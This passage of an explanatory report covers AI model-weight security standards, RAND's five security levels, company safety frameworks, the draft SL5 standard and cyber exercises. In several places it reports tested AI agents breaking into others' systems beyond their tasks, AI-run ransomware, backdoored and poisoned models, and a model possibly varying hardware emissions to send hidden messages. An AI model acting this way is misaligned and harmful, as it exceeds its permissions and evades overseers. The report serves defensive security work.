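# Cybersecurity standards for AI companies and government exercises for AI-enabled cyberattacks

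## What the standards and exercises are meant to prevent

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who have no right to read, change or block them. Companies that train artificial intelligence need to protect customer records and payroll data, as other businesses do. They also need to protect their models, which are expensive to make, cheap to run once copied, and increasingly good at hacking. Governments, AI companies and research institutes have responded with security standards, which set out the protections a company must have, and exercises, in which participants rehearse their response to an attack.

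The measures address three dangers: someone may steal or alter a model; attackers may use AI against hospitals, banks or governments; and a company's own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps without waiting for instructions, may break into someone else's systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 experts, divides the field in much the same way. The division matters because different people can act on each danger, and a measure that works well against one may do nothing about another.

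### Theft and tampering

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called model weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concentrated on weights because nearly the whole cost of developing a model goes into producing this one portable file. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

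No company can recall stolen weights. A company can change a stolen password because it still runs the system the password opens, but stolen weights work on anyone's computers. The company cannot switch off the copy, update it or see what it does. Gekker and colleagues point out that a thief can use a small amount of further training to remove the safeguards trained into the model. The company may not even learn of the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the file and leave the original untouched, as the trade publication SecurityWeek noted. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Newer models overtake a stolen one, but it stays at least as capable as it was on the day of the theft.

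An employee may steal a model's weights. Harm done by someone with authorised access is called an insider threat, and it is hard to prevent at a company whose staff use its models all day. Most of that work does not require permission to read the whole weights file, so a company can let staff run a model through an interface that resists copying. The size of the weights also helps the defender, because moving terabytes of data out of a protected system without permission (exfiltration) is easier to notice than the loss of a training method, which an engineer can memorise. None of this stops distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs without accessing the weights.

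Instead of stealing a model, an attacker may change what it does. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A backdoor is a simple form of subversion. The model behaves normally until it meets a trigger phrase, and then it might, for example, write insecure code. Tampering may not require a break-in. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get round the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. They take this to suggest that a small number would be enough for a model of any size, though today's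 leading models are much larger than those tested.

Theft and tampering violate two of the three properties that security specialists try to protect. The US standards agency wrote all three into a federal standard, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004):

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see the information. A thief who copies model weights breaches it.
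- **Integrity** means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model breaches it.
- **Availability** means that systems work when people need them. Criminals breach it when they encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom to unlock them.

Of the three, availability is probably the worst for a hospital to lose. In the American Hospital Association's *Top 3 Healthcare Cyber Threats in 2026*, John Riggi calls attacks that disrupt it "threat to life crimes" because everyone nearby depends on the hospital being open in an emergency.

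### Attackers who use AI

In an AI-enabled attack, AI does a substantial part of the attacker's work. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) relays a series of warnings from CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, about several such attacks in the autumn of 2026. The attackers changed business records or approval relationships rather than attacking the payment software directly, and the normal payment process then sent the money. In one campaign, AI agents cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In did not disclose how much money went missing.

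Attacks vary in how much of the work AI does. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) describes a September attack in which people and AI shared the work and took a school group's financial data. Digital Health Insights reported that the AI company Anthropic estimated an AI agent had handled 80 to 90 percent of the tasks in one campaign, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The HIPAA Journal's *AI Agent Conducts First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack* reports that researchers at the security company Sysdig have since found what they believe to be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

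AI-assisted attacks mostly use old methods. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as summarised by the email security vendor Paubox, found that fewer than 2.5 percent of its observations of AI-assisted activity involved techniques with little or no precedent. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion in which a person set the goals and AI agents did the work. The intruder tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the victim's cloud systems, but a routine rule restricting changes to those files stopped the attempt. Familiar protections still work, though defenders have less time to apply them. Both sources sell security, but neither finding suggests that AI attacks require new kinds of products.

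Stronger security at the leading AI companies would not have prevented the Indian thefts. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers used publicly available AI hacking platforms, including tools for testing defences. Protecting model weights still matters because a stolen frontier model without its safeguards would be more effective for attacks than most public tools. Exercises can help most with defending against attacks that use public tools, which is the job of banks, hospitals and the governments that help them.

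### AI agents that break into other systems

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. According to The Hacker News, CERT-In has reported something similar in India, where agents that researchers were still testing went beyond their assigned tasks and got into computer systems without permission.

Ordinary corporate security is designed to keep intruders out, and it gives more freedom to whatever is already inside. A company that runs capable agents must also contain its own software, to protect third parties who never agreed to the risk. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for a single task, instead of the full access of the person who started it. They doubt that human approval of each action will scale, because agents generate requests faster than people can consider them and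 reviewers start to approve everything. They also warn against having one agent check another, since models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

### How a standard works, and where it fails

A standard reduces risk in four steps. Someone writes a requirement, such as a hypothetical rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights. The company implements it, and someone checks the implementation. If the company fails the check, the consequ
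ences are serious enough that it fixes the fault.

A requirement can be too vague to be useful. If a company must only "adequately protect" its weights, almost any arrangement complies. Gekker and colleagues instead ask for specific controls, such as encryption and network segmentation, with measurable properties. A precise requirement can still fail to address a threat. For example, two-person approval does not stop poisoned text from arriving with the training data. Drafters who rely on published attacks are likely to leave gaps of this kind, because only a fraction of what attackers do becomes public.

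A company acting in good faith can still leave gaps when it implements a standard. It might enforce two-person approval on its main servers but forget a backup, or a research team might decide that the rule does not cover unfinished models. Ambiguous standards lead teams within the same company to interpret the same sentence differently.

Gekker and colleagues see the widest gap in verification. They write that standards for AI security have multiplied, while regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify that anyone follows them. An inspector can test whether a company's approval policy works by trying to copy the model weights without anyone else's approval, whereas reading the policy shows only that it exists. Companies that expect inspectors only to read the policy will optimise for that, and compliance will become box-checking. Other industries have had this problem. After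 auditors failed to catch the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the consulting work they could sell to the companies they audited.

Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines for fixing flaws based on their severity, such as two weeks for an urgent flaw and four for a high-priority one, followed by a second test to confirm that the fix works. They concede that enforcement will depend on company policy or a regulator. Without either, a company can fail its check and leave the flaws unfixed.

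### How an exercise works, and where it fails

For an exercise, organisers write a scenario, participants make decisions as it unfolds, and observers record findings, usually in an after-action report that lists what went wrong and what to fix. The organisations then make those fixes. In a tabletop exercise, participants only say what they would do, while in a live exercise, teams attack and defend working systems built for the purpose.

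An exercise scenario fails when it rehearses an attack that is more convenient for the defenders than the real one. According to IANS, attackers in India increasingly struck at weekends, on holidays and at other times when fewer people were watching. A bank that practises on a Tuesday morning with every manager present, against an imaginary intruder who takes three days, has not rehearsed the attack it may face.

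Only an exercise can test the decisions people would make during an attack. An AI company that suspects tampering may have to cut off customers' access, halt further training or return to an earlier version of the model that it knows to be safe. All of these are expensive, and Gekker and colleagues stress that someone must hold clear authority to order them. If that person sends a deputy to the exercise, participants learn what the deputy would recommend, not what the decision-maker would order. A tabletop exercise also won't reveal technical problems, such as the earlier version being missing, because participants only talk about restoring it.

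Findings tend to be vague when the people who performed badly in an exercise also write the report. A useful finding states what went wrong, who should fix it and by when, whereas "improve communication" doesn't assign anyone a task.

An exercise ends with a list of weaknesses still to be fixed, and there is good evidence from real attacks that organisations leave such repairs unfinished. In November 2026, CERT-In was still receiving reports of successful intrusions, some of them from firms that had already taken corrective measures after its earlier warnings. In several cases, the attackers returned to a firm that had not fully fixed its known weaknesses.

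### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Companies and governments describe several quite different activities as "testing AI security", and people often cite a good result in one as if it proved a good result in another.

| Test | What the testers do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model's hacking ability | Set the model hacking tasks and measure how far it gets, often before release | Whether anyone could steal the model |
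| Audit of a company's controls | Compare the company's protections with a written list of requirements | Whether the list is right, and whether the controls survive a real attempt |
| Penetration test | Try, with permission, to break into the organisation | Routes that the testers lacked the time, skill or permission to try |
| Exercise of a response | Put decision-makers through an unfolding attack | Whether the defences would have kept the attacker out |

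The evaluation differs from the other three because it examines the model rather than an organisation. It is indirectly relevant to security, since a model that proves very good at hacking should have stronger protection, but the score doesn't measure the protection it has. The testing can also create a risk itself, as OpenAI's July disclosure concerned models undergoing this same sort of evaluation.

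Companies often understaff penetration tests or forbid tactics that a real attacker would use, such as tricking staff or entering the building. Gekker and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence. They judge that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states. Testing whether someone can break into the network will also miss attacks like Pliny's, which did not require breaking in.

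### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a state law, a voluntary accord and a simulated cabinet meeting: what it is meant to prevent, who sets its terms, how compliance or readiness is tested, and what evidence shows that it had an effect.

The people who set the terms deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because few people understand the subject and many of them have something to sell. *AI Security Priorities* recommends more testing and auditing, and three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers. The paper discloses this conflict at length, and RAND had reviewers without a financial stake check whether it had influenced the paper. The recommendations may well be right, but readers should still ask who would be paid to carry them out.

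Evidence that these measures work is the hardest kind to find. Gekker and colleagues say research is still needed on whether organisations that score well on security assessments suffer fewer incidents. Such a study would not be simple, because a company that reports no theft of its model weights may have excellent defences or may have had them copied without a trace.

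## RAND's five security levels and the standards companies set themselves

Whether a company's defences are good enough depends on who is attacking it. AI companies took much of their vocabulary for this from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the strongest states, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A company at SL3, for example, should be able to stop a criminal syndicate but perhaps not an intelligence agency.

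### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four had worked at such companies before, and the rest came from government, the security industry and the study of insider threats. The companies the levels were meant for therefore had a large part in shaping them. This was hard to avoid, since few outsiders know how these companies store their weights. Dan Lahav, a co-author, also co-founded Irregular, which audits AI developers.

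RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 ways an attacker could get access to model weights. It included an attack if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Only five of the 38 are specific to AI. The others include cracking passwords, exploiting software that nobody has updated, finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine, bribing an employee, getting a spy hired and breaking in with guns. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

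The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic protections. RAND rounded their answers to a score from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For criminal syndicates, bribery scored 4 and getting a spy hired scored 1. Both methods scored 5 for the strongest states. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so even a 5 does not mean the attacker would get them.

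The scores are easy to misread because each applies to a single operation. If an attack has a 20 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Yet RAND treated a score of 1 as infeasible when it decided which protections belonged at which level. A company could in principle adopt every measure at its level and still lose its weights to an attacker who kept trying a method RAND had ruled out.

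The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many of those who worked in national security told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of from well-resourced states had never become public. An estimate based on published cases would therefore understate these states' capabilities.

### What each level requires

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the attack | Typical measures added |
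|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
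| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation for weights outside production use |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. SL3 is the first level designed to protect against insiders. SL2 offers no assurance against a company's own staff, although they are one of the biggest risks at that level. A disgruntled researcher has little money but extensive access, and RAND grouped such insiders with criminal syndicates because robust protection against either costs about the same.

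At SL4, a company no longer trusts software to enforce its most important rules. The copy-resistant interface required at SL3 is a program, and an intruder who takes over the right computer might get around it. At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out carries one gigabyte an hour, copying them takes 2,000 hours, or almost twelve weeks, during which someone may notice. Some of the experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and barely affected normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

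Confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model runs, drew far more agreement. RAND called it feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. Methods for auditing AI companies came seventh and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth. The upper levels therefore depend on tools that engineers are still developing.

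RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. Nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Some of the experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

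Because there is so much disagreement about the upper levels, a claim that a company has reached SL4 means little without an explanation of how someone checked it. RAND offered its lists as guidance for security teams and wrote that they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Companies and policymakers still use the level numbers as a convenient shorthand.

### What Anthropic promises

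AI companies set out their own security commitments in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. Typically, a company commits to protecting a model better once the model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, though some laws now require them. In 2024 RAND noted that early frameworks often named the attackers to keep out but did not specify concrete security measures.

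Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The version in force at the start of December, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

The two have many measures in common. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Access to the model weights would be temporary and require a second employee's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. But in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the set of people ASL-3 was supposed to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign government's control. It now excluded every sophisticated insider and every state-compromised insider.

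Anthropic argued that ASL-3 dealt mainly with the danger of many people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said these people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable, but it gives little consideration to a thief who publishes the weights. Everyone would then have access to an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix it as it can fix a jailbreak. The timing also looked bad, because Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model later that month.

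Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its standards in February. Until then it had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic also justified promising less by citing RAND's finding that companies could not yet protect weights against the strongest states, which RAND had meant as a reason to start work early.

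| When a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4 |
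| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research, and central logs that AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic believes that its most dangerous future models will probably need SL4, but does not promise to provide it. It also concedes that the last threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In July it clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times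 report, Anthropic said in November that it had activated part of the policy.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments. It aims to complete most of a list of improvements to harden its internal systems by July 2027. Yet it thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its more experimental security research from May to September so that staff could concentrate on the hardening. It also said it doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 depends on, would be feasible within one to two years.

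Anthropic largely judges its own compliance. Under its policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its security works. Anthropic must commission a fuller outside review only if a model has passed the AI research threshold and the public version of the risk assessment omits important information, or if the trust asks for one.

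The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, then decides for itself what counts as a good argument. This is largely right, although employees, trustees and sometimes outsiders can see and criticise the argument.

Anthropic has shown that it will accept some delay for the sake of security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the company's next frontier model at the end of November to allow time for new protections. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, though here too the company itself will decide what counts as satisfactory.

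### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, and about SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of AI researchers. As RAND defines it, SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates, insiders or states, so Google's recommendation would not cover an attempt by any of them to steal a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Google's own governance bodies judge whether its protections are adequate, and the company has said that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether other developers do.

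OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists security controls, such as restricted access, checks on suppliers and independent security audits, but does not state what class of attacker they should stop. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI expects the controls to stop a foreign intelligence agency or only a criminal gang. Stricter security applies once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

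All three companies thus allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. Each company can defend its exception, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. Together, though, the exceptions could allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI raised the same concern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

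They wanted companies to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable test of protection. For instance, a company might promise that once a model gives novices a certain amount of help with a biological weapon, its security must have withstood an attempt by skilled testers with a million-dollar budget to copy the model's weights. An outsider could check whether the company had kept this promise.

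Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The part of the assessment that covers safeguards, including protection against theft, had a median of 21 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification.

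A company that combined the best practices its peers had already adopted would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not making promises that at least one competitor had made. The low scores may also partly reflect an unrealistic test, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took nuclear engineers decades.

The ratings don't measure how hard a company's weights are to steal. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and acknowledged that the companies' practices might be better or worse. They gave marks for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, and their criteria came from an earlier framework whose lead author also worked on the assessment. Anthropic's score also predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. The raters would probably welcome the new policy's additional outside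 review but not its additional commitments that depend on competitors.

### Open models and distillation

Even perfect protection against the theft of model weights would not stop powerful models from spreading, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a competitor can imitate a closed model through distillation.

RAND accepted that there is no point in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. Companies cannot take back a model once they publish it, so they should assess its dangers first. Guarding a closed model is less useful the sooner another developer will release an equally capable open one. If open models are six months behind the best closed models, preventing theft keeps a dangerous ability out of most people's hands for about six months. Software companies can use that time to fix the flaws that such a model would find. Developers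 that publish their weights still need to stop intruders from tampering with the copy that serves their customers.

Distillation is harder to defend against, because a rival needs only customer accounts and answers to a very large number of questions. In 2024, RAND included it among its 38 methods but thought it fairly difficult. RAND scored it 3 for the strongest states, 2 for other state agencies and criminal syndicates, and 1 for everyone else, and warned that this could change very quickly. The measures at SL3 include limiting how often one customer can query the model and blocking suspicious requests. A rival can get round the limit by opening thousands of accounts, and its questions may look much like any other customer's.

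In October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation under ASL-2, the standard below ASL-3, because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to justify the effort.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen indications that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so distilling their models for that purpose can break a contract.

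If distillation can reproduce most of a model's abilities, a company could reach SL5 and still lose much of its lead. Protecting the weights would still matter, because stealing them gives a rival more than distillation does. A thief gets the complete original without paying to train it, while a rival that distills the model must pay to train its own and gets an imitation that may be poor at anything its questions did not cover. To make distillation harder, a company needs to find out who its customers are and look for coordinated accounts.

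## The draft standard for defending AI models against the strongest states

RAND listed protections that might stop the strongest states but did not write a standard for companies to follow. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began one in March with *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Version 0.1 is a non-binding draft that covers only part of what a company would need, but it is far more specific than the frameworks companies have written for themselves.

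### The authors and the attacker they have in mind

The six authors work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, hosts it, according to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators worked on the technical side, and a separate group of executives advised them.

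The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Google DeepMind's former head of security. They also list two people from the auditing company Irregular, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government systems. The draft requires much stronger security than any of the companies has now, even though companies that help write their own rules tend to make them too easy. But nobody can enforce the draft, so helping with it doesn't commit a company to meeting its requirements.

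Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attacker that RAND did at SL5: the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Such an attacker might recruit an employee, tamper with a chip before delivery, break into a building or feed a model malicious text. The draft protects the weights of "covered models", which each company designates for itself. It also protects the research and software that would help a rival build something comparable, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models.

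The draft standard is mainly meant for a company whose models can do nearly all of its AI research. It argues that, at that stage, the company earns more by using a model to speed up its own work than by having it answer customers. This matters because the draft forbids any outside connection to the network where covered models run, so the company could not sell access to such a model without giving up that isolation.

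### Why the slow work comes first

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Six months is long enough to change passwords and retrain staff, but not to build a shielded building or design a chip. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most of the quicker ones for later.

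Even this schedule may be too slow. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028, and in January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the present course, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does. In that case, the most valuable models would have weaker defences for their first months or years. But a company that starts early may pay for facilities it never uses.

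### What an overlay is

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue is meant to suit many kinds of organisation, so its controls contain blanks. An overlay fills in the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, one control requires organisations to review the risk attached to each job but lets them choose how often. The SL5 draft specifies a review every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

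Organisations with high security needs already use the catalogue, so their staff can quickly see what SL5 would add. But the draft leaves some of the most important blanks empty. The catalogue calls for regular tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but the draft does not say how often, so a company could in principle comply by testing once a decade. The draft also sets no number for its most important technical limit, which is how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights.

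To reach SL5, a company that adopted all of version 0.1 would also need most of the controls in existing government baselines for highly sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map these controls in later versions, starting from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers classified data.

### A sealed network with weight enclaves inside it

The first of the draft's five parts covers remote break-ins. Developers would build, train and use covered models on a network with no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. The network could span several buildings, with encrypted links between them. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so an attacker who found a flaw in one would still have to defeat the other.

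This network contains weight enclaves, isolated areas for the systems that read the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Staff may not write and run code interactively inside. This would be a burden for researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they typically run a line of code, look at the result and then decide what to try next. In an enclave, the company would have to test and sign the code for each new idea before they could run it.

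The rules are looser on the parts of the sealed network outside the enclaves, where models could write and run their own experiments on confined machines without full human review of the code. The draft makes this concession because a company that automated its research but had people check every line of code would lose most of the benefit.

The draft would hinder training across several sites most. Computers that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, but the draft bars direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer over the limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers could carry the updates once a day, but they call this speculative and accept that such training may be infeasible. They also do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the strongest states, even with both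 encryption devices.

### How a bandwidth limit slows a thief

As in RAND's SL4, hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave, so the limit holds even if all the other defences fail. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries one terabyte (eight trillion bits) in 800 seconds. The speeds and sizes below are illustrative and do not come from the draft.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | One terabyte of weights | A 50-kilobyte text (about 8,000 words) |
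|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Far less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.004 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.4 seconds |

A thief who used the whole connection for 93 days would crowd out legitimate traffic, and someone would probably investigate. Using a tenth of the capacity would make the theft easier to hide, but it would then take two and a half years, and newer models would have overtaken the stolen one by the time it finished. The thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. If several enclaves held the same model, each with its own connection, the thief could also take a different piece from each. A company therefore has to set the limit for all its copies together.

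*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) pursues the same goal differently, by checking a model's outputs for signs of theft. It aims to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

One megabit per second still carries almost 11 gigabytes a day, far more text than a research team could read. A company can save capacity by sending out only a model's conclusions, or by having the covered model write a plan that a weaker model outside the enclave carries out. The draft warns that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. A model that produced long videos, for instance, would be harder to protect this way.

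The limit's main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that it can't protect secrets that take up little data. A new training method might fit into a few pages, and any usable connection is fast enough to leak it. The same is true of some of what models discover. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A spy who wanted those discoveries might not need to steal the model that made them.

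The limit also doesn't stop anyone from tampering with a model, because it applies only to outgoing data. Large legitimate transfers go by disk, which a thief might try to steal, so the company has to protect the encryption keys and the people who carry the disks as carefully as it protects the network.

### Buildings that leak no signals

An attacker may not need a network. Computers give off faint radio signals and their power use varies slightly as they work, and a well-equipped eavesdropper nearby can extract information from both. The draft bases its protections against this on the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle the most sensitive secrets.

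Every machine on the sealed network would be kept in a "Red Zone", a space enclosed by continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding, soundproofing and its own power conditioning. Windows would be allowed only where safety codes require them. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following them in. Racks holding covered models would have further shielding that cuts signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power, partly because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send hidden messages.

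In their daily work, researchers could not bring in a phone or join a video call, and they could work remotely only from another building that met the same standard. The draft standard does not yet settle how much of this is necessary, including whether a weight enclave needs its own building or only its own rack, and whether weaker shielding would be enough. The answers could change construction costs considerably, but a company that wants to be ready by 2028 would have to start building before it has them.

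### Chips that distrust their own servers

AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators. Each accelerator sits in a server whose main processor, the host, sends it work and can usually read its memory. An intruder who takes over the host can therefore try to copy the weights while the model is running, when disk encryption no longer protects them.

The draft calls for accelerators that deny the host access to the data they process. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host could access them. Accelerators would also encrypt the traffic between them, refuse unsigned code and give cryptographic proof of which approved software they were running. They would have to detect physical tampering and might respond by erasing their contents.

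Commercial chips do not yet do all this. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell generation depends partly on the main processor, and chipmakers do not promise that their hardware will withstand a physical attack. Current chips also have no defence against attacks that combine individually harmless operations. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers, another rounds them and a third writes results to a log. The three could leak part of the model's weights if they were run in the wrong order on the wrong data.

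Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. A chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as a research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated in 2024. Or engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify each of those. This would need no help from chipmakers but would make the software harder to write. Either remedy would slow researchers who want to try a new kind of calculation.

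AI companies cannot fix the hardware alone. Chipmakers decide on security features years before a chip ships, so an AI company must persuade them while the chip is still being designed. The draft standard lists the availability of suitable accelerators in time as an open question. If they are not available, a company could have the sealed network and the shielded building and still have to trust servers that a skilled intruder might control.

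### Vetting staff and requiring two people

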